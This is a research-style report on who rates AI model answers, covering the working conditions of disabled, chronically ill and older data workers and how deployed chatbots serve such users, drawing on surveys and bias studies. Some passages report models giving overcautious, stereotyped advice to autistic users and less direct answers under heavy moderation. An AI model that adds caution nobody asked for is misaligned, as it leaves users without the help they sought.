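Working from home at hours they choose suits people whose illness makes a workplace difficult but leaves them able to read a screen and answer questions. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had gone back to online work because she had caught COVID three times while working on site, with worse long COVID after each infection. One of Rechkemmer and Yin's respondents had end-stage kidney failure and worked on Mechanical Turk during dialysis. Another had anxiety and depression so severe that he had been unable to hold a regular job.

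Time limits often make the work itself difficult. Among respondents to the 2025 union survey, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them thought the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker for the contractor Telus said raters who go over the estimate receive no pay for the extra minutes. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, someone who needs ten minutes for a five-minute task would then earn $7.50 an hour. On some Outlier projects, the task expires when the time runs out, and the worker receives no pay for it.

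Rechkemmer and Yin found that disabled workers had trouble finishing tasks in time more often than non-disabled workers did, and 40% of the disabled workers had trouble more often than "sometimes". In a follow-up survey of 31 disabled workers, a man with a neuromuscular disease said he could not click fast enough and usually took twice as long as others. Ten of the 31 had lost income because pain, fatigue or general discomfort stopped them from working or from finishing tasks.

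Unpaid qualifying tests may deter slow workers before their first paid task. In the union survey, 53% of respondents received no pay for these tests, and passing one did not guarantee work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Unpaid time is bad for any worker, but it is worse for someone who can manage only a few hours at a screen each day.

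Some tasks are designed in ways that exclude people. Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier researchers who checked a sample of Mechanical Turk tasks against web accessibility guidelines and concluded that people with a wide range of conditions might have trouble with them. Sliders, for example, are hard to move for a person who controls the computer by voice. The people most affected would be those who gave up and left, and a survey of current workers cannot reach them. So the share of workers with difficulty seeing, 2%, may depend on how tasks are designed as much as on who wanted the work.

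A Chinese case suggests that this kind of exclusion is avoidable. *Good for tech*, a study based on 19 interviews and two field trips between 2020 and 2021, describes an annotation team run by a disabled people's organisation. Its blind and partially sighted members sorted requests to voice-controlled home devices by what the user seemed to want. They could do this because the organisation had persuaded its client, a large technology company, to make the labelling system work with screen readers. The team outperformed many non-disabled competitors, and its members stayed longer in the job, partly because other employers would not hire them. The team was an exception among Chinese annotation programmes, according to the study.

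Data work can also cause ill health. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports chronic eye strain and back pain among workers who label images and sound for long hours at very low pay. Inclusivedesign.ca claims, without giving figures, that such work falls disproportionately on under-employed disabled people in poorer countries. Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot show whether people took up the work because they were ill or became ill while doing it.

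### Why so few are over 65

In the Oxford Economics survey, 10% of respondents were aged 55 to 64, 2% were 65 to 74, and none were older. Retirement accounts for much of the shortage of older workers, since people over 65 are only about 7% of the American labour force. The gap between 7% and 2% needs another explanation, especially because part-time work from home might appeal to retired people. Only 3% of Outlier's respondents were retired.

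Speed is one plausible cause. In 2020, Mills-Finnerty and colleagues gave online workers aged 30 and over three short tests of attention. Older participants reacted more slowly on two of them, but accuracy did not decline with age on any. Tight time limits would therefore penalise older people even if their judgements were just as good. This evidence is indirect, because the tests measured reactions to letters, words and cartoon fish, not reading two chatbot answers. The participants were also already on Mechanical Turk, and older people who were not might be slower or less at ease with computers.

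The researchers had trouble finding older workers. They aimed for 50 people in each ten-year age group up to the over-80s, and acknowledged that this was overambitious for those over 60. Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason. Rechkemmer and Yin cite studies in which people with little technical knowledge found the structure of crowdwork platforms and the task instructions daunting. But none of these surveys asked people over 65 who don't do data work whether they had heard of it, tried it or wanted it, so the surveys can't show which obstacle matters most.

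Workers outside the United States may be younger still. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*, a survey of 57 data workers in Kenya, found an average age of around 27. The sample is tiny and Kenya's population is young, but the result suggests that moving rating work abroad could make a company's pool of raters younger.

The disabled workers in these surveys cannot be taken to represent older workers. On Mechanical Turk, Rechkemmer and Yin found no significant difference in age between disabled and non-disabled respondents, whose average age was 37.

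### The move to specialists

Developers now buy much of their data from professionals. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that companies contract lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade AI answers. They put the annualised AI-training revenue of one supplier, Handshake, at nearly $1 billion. Mercor, the best-known supplier, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms offering professionals $100 an hour or more.

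Mercor selects workers differently from a crowdwork site. Applicants submit their details and then take an interview with an AI system tailored to their field (Fortune, 2026). The work is fully remote. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) follows a worker it calls Katya. She had to turn on her camera and talk to a disembodied voice named Melvin, and later agreed to a background check and monitoring software. Mercor cancelled her first project within days. Her next offer came with 45 minutes' notice of an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

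Remote work at this rate could be a very good job for a wheelchair user with a law degree. A spoken interview may be a serious obstacle for a deaf applicant or someone who stammers, unless the company offers another format. Sudden starts and cancellations would also be hard for someone who has to plan around treatment or fatigue. These are inferences from how the process works, and Mercor does not appear to have published pass rates or other figures that could be used to test them.

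There also seem to be no published data on the age or disability of Mercor's contractors. Mercor's website gives an average rate of $90 an hour and the total it pays out each day. The union survey included at least one Mercor worker but did not report results by employer. The Outlier survey is the closest available guide to an educated workforce. Of its respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share of the US workforce, and 41% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree. A third were aged 35 to 44, and another third were older. As a group, they were older than the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, most of whom were under 35, but the difference is in the share who were middle-aged.

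Asking for credentials could exclude some groups and favour others. Disabled Americans are less likely than others to have a degree, so a degree requirement will tend to exclude them. A requirement for professional experience favours people in their forties and fifties over recent graduates. But Handshake began as a job site for college graduates, so it probably has few users over 65.

The job market also affects who does this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Developments Today's *An AI labor market story that starts with exclusion* summarises a Guardian report on five workers aged 50 and over who had turned to AI training. One did so after a long period of unemployment in which his family slept in a vehicle for months. Older professionals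 who cannot find other work may be taking up AI training in greater numbers, but five cases are too few to estimate how many.

Specialist knowledge is also different from living with a condition. A doctor can tell whether an answer about insulin gives a safe dose, but may not notice that a patient with a tremor couldn't follow the instructions, or that they are too long for someone who is exhausted. Some doctors are disabled or chronically ill themselves, but a firm that recruits them for their medical qualifications has no particular reason to find out. A patient without a degree might notice the problem immediately, but would not qualify for the project.

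The change may give each specialist more influence than a traditional rater had. Katya's first project had several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. If an AI grader applies a rubric to a model's answers, one person's criterion can affect many scores. A disabled specialist could add a criterion that essential information must never appear only in a table. But general rating continues. Among Outlier's respondents, 13% worked mainly on projects for generalists, and only 3% worked mainly on projects to write criteria.

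### Whose judgement the ratings record

These workers can rarely be traced to a particular model. Katya's managers referred only to "the client". Respondents to the union survey worked for 28 different suppliers, and one of the largest, GlobalLogic, hires some of its workers through at least seven subcontractors. Many workers have also signed non-disclosure agreements. Even if a third of all data workers were disabled, the share among those who compared answers for Claude or ChatGPT might be much lower or much higher.

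The second gap is between what workers prefer and what they are allowed to choose. One search rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he ranks results by how well they meet the user's needs, which may differ from his own. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A former Outlier worker complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective. Under these conditions, raters are often safest choosing the answer a reviewer is likely to approve, even if they prefer another.

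One of Rechkemmer and Yin's respondents, who had depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and generalised anxiety disorder, believed that some clients wanted particular responses: "my answers were not mainstream and so they rejected me". Several autistic workers and workers with mental health conditions described a similar worry about subjective tasks. Workers aren't paid for rejected tasks, and a lower approval rating can exclude them from better-paid ones. These are individual accounts, and the clients may have had other reasons for rejecting the work, but workers who expect to be rejected have a reason to hide their preferences or avoid subjective tasks.

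*Good for tech* describes how workers come to suppress their own view, though the surveys don't report how often this happens. At the Chinese organisation, a second team, made up mostly of wheelchair users, judged whether recorded speech was clear. A quality checker sampled their work and returned the whole set if fewer than 98% of the labels were correct. The annotators often heard a recording differently from the checker, so they trained themselves to listen as the checker did. The organisation's annotators also met the client's developers every week to discuss problems and suggest improvements, and the developers often changed the product in response. Few of the American workers in these surveys describe similar contact, and some had trouble getting replies to their emails.

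## What disabled, older and chronically ill users need, and how deployed models serve them

Leaving disabled people out of the rater pool does the most harm where they want something other users don't, because non-disabled raters can often choose well for them when both want the same thing. In surveys and interviews, blind, autistic and chronically ill people want accurate, clear answers, as other users do, but they differ from other users, and often from one another, in the length, detail, tone and caution they prefer. Researchers have also tested models and found worse answers when a question mentions a disability, though these tests can't show whether raters caused the problem.

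### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports on an American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) survey of 1,735 US adults, conducted between July and October 2025. All used AI at least occasionally, and 1,070 reported a disability or health condition. The largest groups had a chronic health condition (524 people), a mental health condition (460), or blindness or low vision (368). The sample also included 128 autistic people and 88 who were deaf or hard of hearing, and many participants belonged to more than one group. There were 180 people over 65, but only nine people with an intellectual disability, too few to support any finding about that group.

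The survey is a better guide to what disabled people do with AI than to how they want a chatbot to write. AFB counted voice assistants such as Siri, automatic captions and self-driving cars as AI, and the results include no question about the length or wording of answers. People who had tried AI and given up on it are not included. Shock and Silverman (2026) analyse the survey's employment answers in *Working with the Machine* and note that 72% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree.

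Disability made little difference to everyday uses. Among disabled participants, 58% used AI for notes and writing, compared with 64% of the others. Age mattered more, with 71% of those aged 18 to 25 using it this way but only 43% of those over 65. The survey doesn't report separately what older people wanted from AI, so it doesn't explain why they used it less for writing.

Disabled people more often used AI in place of a sense such as sight, with about 44% using it to describe images, compared with 26% of non-disabled participants. They were also more likely to report that an AI mistake had hurt them or made their lives harder. The percentages below are the number of people reporting harm divided by the approximate number in each group who used the tool.

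| Tool | Disabled users reporting harm | Non-disabled users reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 121 (about 13%) | 76 (about 13%) |
| Captions | 72 (about 16%) | 15 (about 6%) |
| Image descriptions | 91 (about 19%) | 15 (about 9%) |

Voice assistants caused trouble equally often in both groups. The groups differed on captions and image descriptions, probably because deaf or blind people depend on them more and have fewer ways to check them. One participant used AI to read the directions on a tube of cream and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", a mistake that was harmless only because it was obvious.

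Users may not notice less obvious mistakes. Among people who used image descriptions, 56.3% of disabled people called them mostly accurate, compared with 46.4% of non-disabled people. Among people who used captions, the figures were 50.5% and 58.5%. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people find it easier to catch errors in captions than in image descriptions.

Blind raters can judge whether an image description is usable, but they may still need a sighted colleague to check that it is true. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, only 311 of 549 AI answers (57%) were correct. When participants asked for text or graphics to be read out, 35% of answers contained something false. Yet blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026), which also dealt with questions about images, considered 83%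 of their interactions successful. The two studies used different systems and tasks, so the gap between 57% and 83% doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed.

### What most users ask for

The best available comparison with general users comes from the 1,500 raters in the PRISM dataset. One survey question asked them to write a few sentences telling an AI model how it should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted the replies into categories and counted how many people wanted or rejected each quality.

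| Quality | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and support | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Being easy to understand | 291 | 0 | 1 |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| Customisation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |

Truthfulness was the only quality that close to half of the participants mentioned. The last column is more useful because it indicates where giving disabled users what they want would annoy someone else. Participants may also have wanted qualities they didn't mention, since replies averaged 40 words and people may have left out what they took for granted.

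The categories are also coarse. "Being easy to understand" combines plain wording, brevity and openness about sources, and the researchers deliberately left out finer requests about length and style. Two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately. Some of these general users were presumably disabled, though the data don't show which ones.

### Needs that cost other users little

Accuracy is the clearest need that disabled and non-disabled users share, and nobody in PRISM asked for less accurate answers. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who used chatbots and online forums to solve computer problems. The interviewees complained of invented information, broken links and contradictory suggestions. These would annoy a sighted user too, though a blind user may lose more time finding out that a menu doesn't exist.

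Ratings can fail to favour accurate answers even when disabled and non-disabled people both want them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. So non-disabled raters can stand in for disabled raters on accuracy only as far as they can recognise it.

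Instructions can also be made to work without sight by adding a few words. Participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study received steps such as "click the green button", which are useless to someone listening to a screen reader. An answer could name the button and add the keyboard shortcut, and sighted users could skip the extra words. But sighted raters have no particular reason to choose that version. If they chose between the two at random, a handful of blind raters who always chose the keyboard version would tend to give it a majority. Without blind raters, neither version would be favored on average, so even a need this easy to meet may not show up in the data.

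The same layout can usually serve both sighted readers and people who use screen readers. Sighted readers skim a page by its headings and lists, while a screen reader presents it in sequence. Headings marked in the page's code let listeners jump between sections and look no different to anyone else. The step-by-step instructions that blind participants wanted should also suit most people trying to fix a computer. Needs conflict only when the visual arrangement carries information, as in a diagram or a badly coded table.

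Plain wording has wide support. One AFB participant with autism and ADHD described the technical documents people use to learn AI as "a wall of text". Another, who had trouble focusing, valued AI for breaking assignments into small steps without getting impatient. *NeuroBridge* (2025) summarises research in which many, but not all, autistic people preferred direct, literal language. Only one PRISM participant objected to answers that are easy to understand. Even so, very plain wording could fail some users. Some people with intellectual disabilities need very short sentences and familiar words, but a lawyer asking about a contract might find such an answer useless. AFB's survey included only nine people in this group, too few to show how plain an answer can be before it stops being useful to others.

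Being interrupted by voice assistants is another common annoyance that disabled people feel more sharply. A participant who stutters told AFB that the assistants treat a long pause as the end of a request. More natural conversation, including waiting until the speaker has finished, was the most common wish among all participants, at 28.5% of responses. A longer wait would slow down people who speak quickly, so AFB recommends letting users set the response time.

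### Needs that pull in different directions

Participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study found chatbots too wordy. In *Say It My Way*, the median response was 242 words in the laboratory and 160 in the diary part of the study. At an ordinary speaking pace, 242 words take about a minute and a half to hear. Many screen-reader users listen much faster, but they still can't glance down the page for the one line they need.

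Shorter answers would not suit every blind person, though. In the diary study, a man who made clay sculptures wanted to know how sighted people would interpret them. The first description often had too little detail for him, so he asked for more, such as the size of a mug's handle relative to its body. Another participant wanted quick answers. The length of the first answer matters even when users can ask for more, because many participants avoided follow-up questions, which took time and felt awkward to speak into a phone in public.

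Brief answers might not disappoint the sighted majority. Some PRISM participants asked for concise answers, and the analysis doesn't show how many wanted long ones. Blind and sighted users plausibly disagree about length, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do. The disagreement among blind users is better documented.

Blind users also differ over which details to include. In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people aged 41 to 74 compared answers from a purpose-built assistant with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. They rated the assistant's messages 15% higher for quality and were satisfied with the amount of detail, but they differed on when to describe colours and whether phrases such as "I see your point" were acceptable. Half had been blind from birth, and people who remember colours may find descriptions of them more useful. Because the study had only eight participants and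 used prepared photographs, it can show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

Disabled people disagree about the tone they want from AI, much as everyone else does. In PRISM, 131 people wanted AI to seem human and 76 did not. About 9% of AFB's disabled participants had used AI for therapy or mental health support, compared with 7% of the others. Some users wanted empathy and got practical solutions, or the reverse. One participant with physical and mental health disabilities felt less judged by a bot. Another complained to a chatbot about chronic illness and was shocked when it asked whether they had heard of the "death positivity movement". Friendly wording would not have fixed that answer, but someone with a long-term illness might have recognised at once how it would sound.

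Medical caution can protect some users but fail others. Four AFB participants reported harms to safety from AI therapy, such as a suggestion to diet made to a person with an eating disorder. Ordinary advice can be dangerous for someone with a particular condition. But a general rule of sending people to a doctor has drawbacks for those who are already ill. In the past two years, 27.7% of disabled participants had been refused a treatment or insurance cover for it, against 10.8% of others. In nearly a quarter of all refusals, a doctor had declined to approve what the patient wanted, so "ask your doctor" sends some of these users back to a doctor who has already refused them.

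Caution about a user's disability can itself be a fault. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how models' advice changed when a user mentioned being autistic. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes about autism. In one, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. The models produced 120 versions of each dilemma. After checking that the advice shifted when a user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite, the researchers compared prompts that disclosed autism with prompts that didn't, collecting 345,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

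Disclosing autism made the models more likely to recommend avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. In interviews about the results, some of the eleven autistic participants found the advice affirming, while others called it infantilising or worried that it would keep vulnerable people from meeting their social needs. If these people rated the answers, their choices would partly cancel out.

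Experts might also prefer different answers. Wohn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autistic participants preferred a chatbot's advice on workplace communication to a person's, partly for its structure and earnest tone. Qualified practitioners warned that some of the advice was misleading or harmful and seemed to assume a non-autistic point of view. If a developer collected ratings from only one of these groups, its idea of a good answer would depend on which group it chose.

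Personal settings could resolve many of these conflicts. AFB's blind participants were especially likely to consider customisation essential, and few people in PRISM objected to it. But settings have to be easy to find, and personalisation may require information that users would rather keep private. In AFB's survey, 36% of disabled and 43% of non-disabled participants put privacy ahead of AI's benefits. A request such as "give me short steps and no tables" reveals less than a diagnosis and is less likely to lead to stereotyping.

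### Testing answers about disability

Users' complaints don't show how often models fail. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested 21 models by asking the same questions with and without mention of a disability. For example, they asked how parents can support children's education at home, and asked the same about children with vision impairments. They paired 234 ordinary questions with 2,106 disability-related ones, covering nine types of disability and six subjects, including healthcare, finance and technology. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

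The language model Qwen2.5-72B graded each answer for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Its scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). Two other programs measured emotional tone and how favourably the answer portrayed people. Panda and colleagues then counted the pairs in which the disability-related answer scored at least 5% lower than the other answer.

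On the quality grade, this happened in 49% of pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all models, the rate ranged from 23% to 57%. Results were worst for questions about speech impairments and, by subject, for technology, both at 48%. Healthcare was at 43%. In some errors, models confused one disability with another, recommending a screen reader to people with hearing impairments and captions to people who couldn't see.

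Panda and colleagues write that answers about hearing were over 67% more negative, but under their formula this figure is the share of pairs in which the answer about hearing had a lower tone score, perhaps only slightly lower. They don't report how often two equally good answers would differ by 5%. Across models, the rates for tone and portrayal mostly lie between 50% and 60%, not far from what chance could produce. An answer about hearing loss must also use words such as "loss", which a program that scores individual words may count as negative.

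The quality results are more convincing. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about vision, the average grade fell by much more than chance would explain, and the confusions between disabilities are errors by any standard. But a question about a blind child's schooling requires more specialised knowledge than one about schooling in general, so some of the drop may be because the questions were harder. An AI model also helped write the questions, most of which concern support for disabled people. The test doesn't cover disabled users who ask ordinary questions without mentioning a disability.

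*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) looked for prejudice in generated text about hiring. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote conversations between two managers discussing a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles added gender, nationality or caste. The researchers defined eight kinds of harm, such as treating a candidate as childlike, inspiring or superhuman because of a disability. Two or three of the researchers labelled 165 of the 2,820 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 labelled the rest.

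At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. The models often praised autistic candidates for supposed powers of focus, and one described a hypothetical developer "who writes bug-free code". With blind candidates, they mostly discussed whether technology would let them do the job. Standard tools for detecting toxic text, including OpenAI's, flagged none of this, so an AI developer who relied on them to screen training data would have missed it.

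The 99.7% is not a rate of discrimination in hiring, because the prompt told the imaginary managers about the disability and asked them to discuss the candidate. Some definitions of harm are also broad. One of the examples is "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else", which some disabled people would find patronising and others might say about themselves. The comparison group had only 60 conversations, and several of the harms can hardly occur when nobody has mentioned a disability. Because the scores are so close to the maximum, the test also can't show which models are better or whether a new version has improved.

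AFB's survey suggests a more modest problem in actual hiring, though it covers a different part of the process. Among job seekers who had taken an automated test or interview, 10% of disabled people and 5% of others ran out of time, and 15% of disabled people and 5% of others had some other trouble. One blind applicant closed their screen reader to satisfy the test's security warnings and hired a friend to click the buttons. These problems come from the test's design, so making a model less biased against blind people would not fix them.

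All the models in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may confuse disabilities less often, since Panda and colleagues found that factual quality tended to improve with model size. Tone and portrayal did not, so newer models may still produce the stereotypes.

### Why a bad answer does not identify its cause

The model that recommended a screen reader to people who can't hear could have made that mistake for several reasons. Its pretraining text may have lumped all disabilities together. Its developer may have included so few questions about deafness in later training that nobody corrected the mistake. Or raters may have seen such an answer and approved it because they didn't know what a screen reader does.

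Stereotypes very probably enter models before any rater is involved. Wohn and colleagues cite research that found stereotypes about autism in the numerical representations of words that language models learn from ordinary text. Phutane and colleagues found the stereotype of the autistic genius, familiar from film and television, in models from several companies. A common source such as the web would explain this well, but the resemblance isn't proof, because shared suppliers of raters could also make different companies' models alike.

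Developer policy is a more likely explanation for some kinds of caution. Panda and colleagues suggest that models made fewer mistakes about mental health partly because companies moderate the subject closely, and that this moderation also made the answers less direct. If a company instructs its model to avoid risk, autistic users may get overcautious advice even if every rater preferred bolder advice. Some other failures have nothing to do with preference training. For example, a voice assistant that interrupts a person who stutters may have too short a time limit.

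One result suggests that the problem comes from later training or the lack of it. In a preliminary experiment, Panda and colleagues improved the answers by prompting the model to take disability into account. The model must already have had some of the relevant knowledge but not used it by default. Better preference data might teach it to use that knowledge, but so might a written rule or a few hundred good examples. Raters can also share responsibility for a fault they did not create, if the developer relied on them to catch it and they could not notice it.

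Researchers could separate some of these causes by testing the same model at different stages. OLMo 2, one of the models in *ABLEIST*, would suit this because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions from before and after preference training. If the earlier version already describes autistic programmers as superhuman, raters did not introduce the stereotype. If the stereotype appears or grows only afterwards, preference training is the most likely cause. Even then, the change could come from the raters' tastes, their instructions or the choice of prompts. To separate those, researchers would need to have disabled and non-disabled people rate the same answers, and test the reward model trained on their choices.

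## Whether raters from different groups judge the same text differently

If disabled and non-disabled raters made the same choices, a reward model would be much the same whoever was in the rater pool. Researchers can test this directly by showing both groups the same text, but they have done so mainly with offensive or harmful text. They have found modest average differences between groups and much larger differences between individuals. They have rarely compared groups on how helpful an answer is, which matters more for everyday use of a chatbot.

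### Disabled and non-disabled people on the same comments

The clearest comparison concerns ableism, meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit, and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through Prolific, and each person scored up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. Four language models from 2024 also scored all 200 comments.

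| Average score | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point less ableist than disabled people did. The effect size, r, was 0.29, close to medium by the usual convention. The two groups gave the other comments almost the same scores, so disabled people were not simply rating everything higher.

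The choice of comments may have widened the gap, because the researchers searched for posts that disabled people had already publicly called ableist or offensive. The non-disabled group had only sixty people, who rated up to ten comments each, so each comment received at most three of their ratings on average. The test also did not adjust for differences in age or politics. However, everyone received the same definition of ableism, which may have made the gap narrower than it would be in ordinary rating work.

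The models erred in different directions. Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude rated ableist comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did, while Llama's scores were close to theirs. On ableism, Gemini's scores were too low and Claude's too high, while GPT-4 and Llama did not differ significantly from disabled people. Claude and Llama also gave harmless comments ableism scores that were too high. One such comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0.

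The models had particular trouble with insults that look like compliments. One comment told someone that autism is a gift that makes them smart. Disabled people gave it a toxicity rating of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models would therefore get biased ratings, and the bias would depend on the model. Part of the gap may be because only the people received definitions of toxicity and ableism.

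### Disagreement among disabled people

Disabled people also disagree with one another about what is ableist. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) asked 110 people to mark up a short story about a character who shared their disability. GPT-4o wrote a story for each of seven groups, and the researchers regenerated the stories until at least two-thirds of the pilot readers found ableism in them. All the participants had a degree and some training in diversity or disability. They produced 276 annotations, 210 on single sentences and 66 on a whole story.

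Smith and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.175 among people with reduced mobility to 0.396 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities, and was 0.303 among blind participants. Each group read a different story, so the differences between groups may come from the stories rather than the people. But agreement was low in all seven groups, even though the participants had similar training and had read the same definitions. In five groups, a majority still found the story as a whole ableist.

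One sentence in the story about a blind woman described her sense of accomplishment as the smell of fresh coffee filled the room. In a follow-up study, a third of participants considered the sentence ableist. If a third of all blind people would object to it, a pool with one blind rater would miss the objection two times out of three. With three blind raters, there would be about a 30% chance that none objected and only a 26% chance that a majority did. So one or two disabled raters cannot represent a group, and a majority vote can miss a common objection even when every rater is disabled.

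People in a group can disagree with one another and still differ, on average, from people in another group. Height varies within every country, for example, yet average heights differ between countries. But Smith and colleagues had only disabled participants, so they could not check whether disabled people agree more with one another than with non-disabled people.

### Age

Researchers know more about age because they record it more often. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, describe POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people who were chosen to match the US population on age, sex and race. Only 262 of them rated how offensive Reddit comments were, on a five-point scale. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher on average than people aged 18 to 25 who saw the same comments, and those over 65 gave scores 0.12 points higher. Most age groups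 in between gave slightly lower scores than the youngest.

People over 65 were thus closer to the youngest adults than to people a few years younger than themselves. This uneven pattern may be partly due to chance in who took part. The ten age bands averaged about 26 people each, and each person rated about 50 comments. Pei and Jurgens adjusted for the comment but not for the habits of individual raters, so a few easily offended people could have raised the figure for a whole band.

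Another 506 people rated the politeness of emails. Those aged 18 to 25 found the emails less polite than every older group did. The gap was 0.21 points with people over 65 and 0.29 points with people aged 25 to 29. On a third task, finding the answer to a question in a passage of text, people over 65 did about as well as the youngest group. That counts against treating an older rater's unusual choices as a sign of poor comprehension.

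The direction of an age difference can also depend on whose opinion a rater is asked for. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Participants judged whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, then predicted how the average American would answer. Compared with younger people, those aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment themselves, but 1.27 times the odds of expecting the average American to accept it. If 30% of younger people had given each answer, about 27% and 35% of older people would have done so, respectively. The paper's discussion reverses the age result for personal opinions, but its results table gives the direction reported here.

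Two developers could therefore use the same pool and measure opposite age effects. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to judge by what the prompt's writer wanted, while Community Alignment's participants gave their own opinion. People over 67 may find it harder than others do to separate the two. The answers this age group gave for themselves matched their predictions for the average American 90% of the time, the highest rate of any group, compared with 73% for LGBTQ+ participants. They may have held more typical views, or overestimated how many people shared them.

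Lerner and colleagues also trained programs to predict people's answers about the average American. A program trained on older people's answers predicted other answers from that age group with 59% accuracy, while one trained on younger people's answers reached 63%. Guessing would score 50%, so neither program predicted well, but the result shows that collecting data from a group does not automatically make a program better at predicting that group's answers. Because the age groups were divided at 38, we can learn little from them about people in their seventies, and the survey included no question about disability.

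*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people in a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. It divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else, so a result of 1 means that the group has no distinctive pattern. The test used part of the DICES data, in which 104 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The results for the three age groups were between 0.97 and 1.05, and none differed significantly from 1. Some combinations of gender and ethnicity did show a distinctive pattern. However, the age groups in DICES are broad, so the test could have missed a difference specific to people over 65.

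Age also mattered in a second dataset, for which about 4,300 people in eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media posts. The result was 1.07 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50, both significant. For people over 50 it was 1.00 overall, which indicates no distinctive pattern, but 2.2 in China and culturally related countries. An age effect measured in one country may therefore not exist in another, and developers who move rating work abroad cannot assume that older raters there share the views of older users at home.

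### Why a group average is a poor guide to one person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest reason to doubt that demographic groups explain much of the difference in how raters judge text. They trained Llama 3 to predict the score a particular person had given a text, using five datasets with 2,614 raters in total. Three of the datasets were POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, its politeness ratings, and part of DICES. They gave one version of the model only the text, and gave other versions the text along with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

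Demographic details improved the predictions a little, but each rater's identifying number improved them far more, because it let the model learn that person's habits. Adding demographic details to the number made no substantial difference. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on raters who were not in its training data, the details barely helped. Most of their earlier benefit had come from raters with a unique combination of characteristics. If only one rater in the data is a Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her just as her number does.

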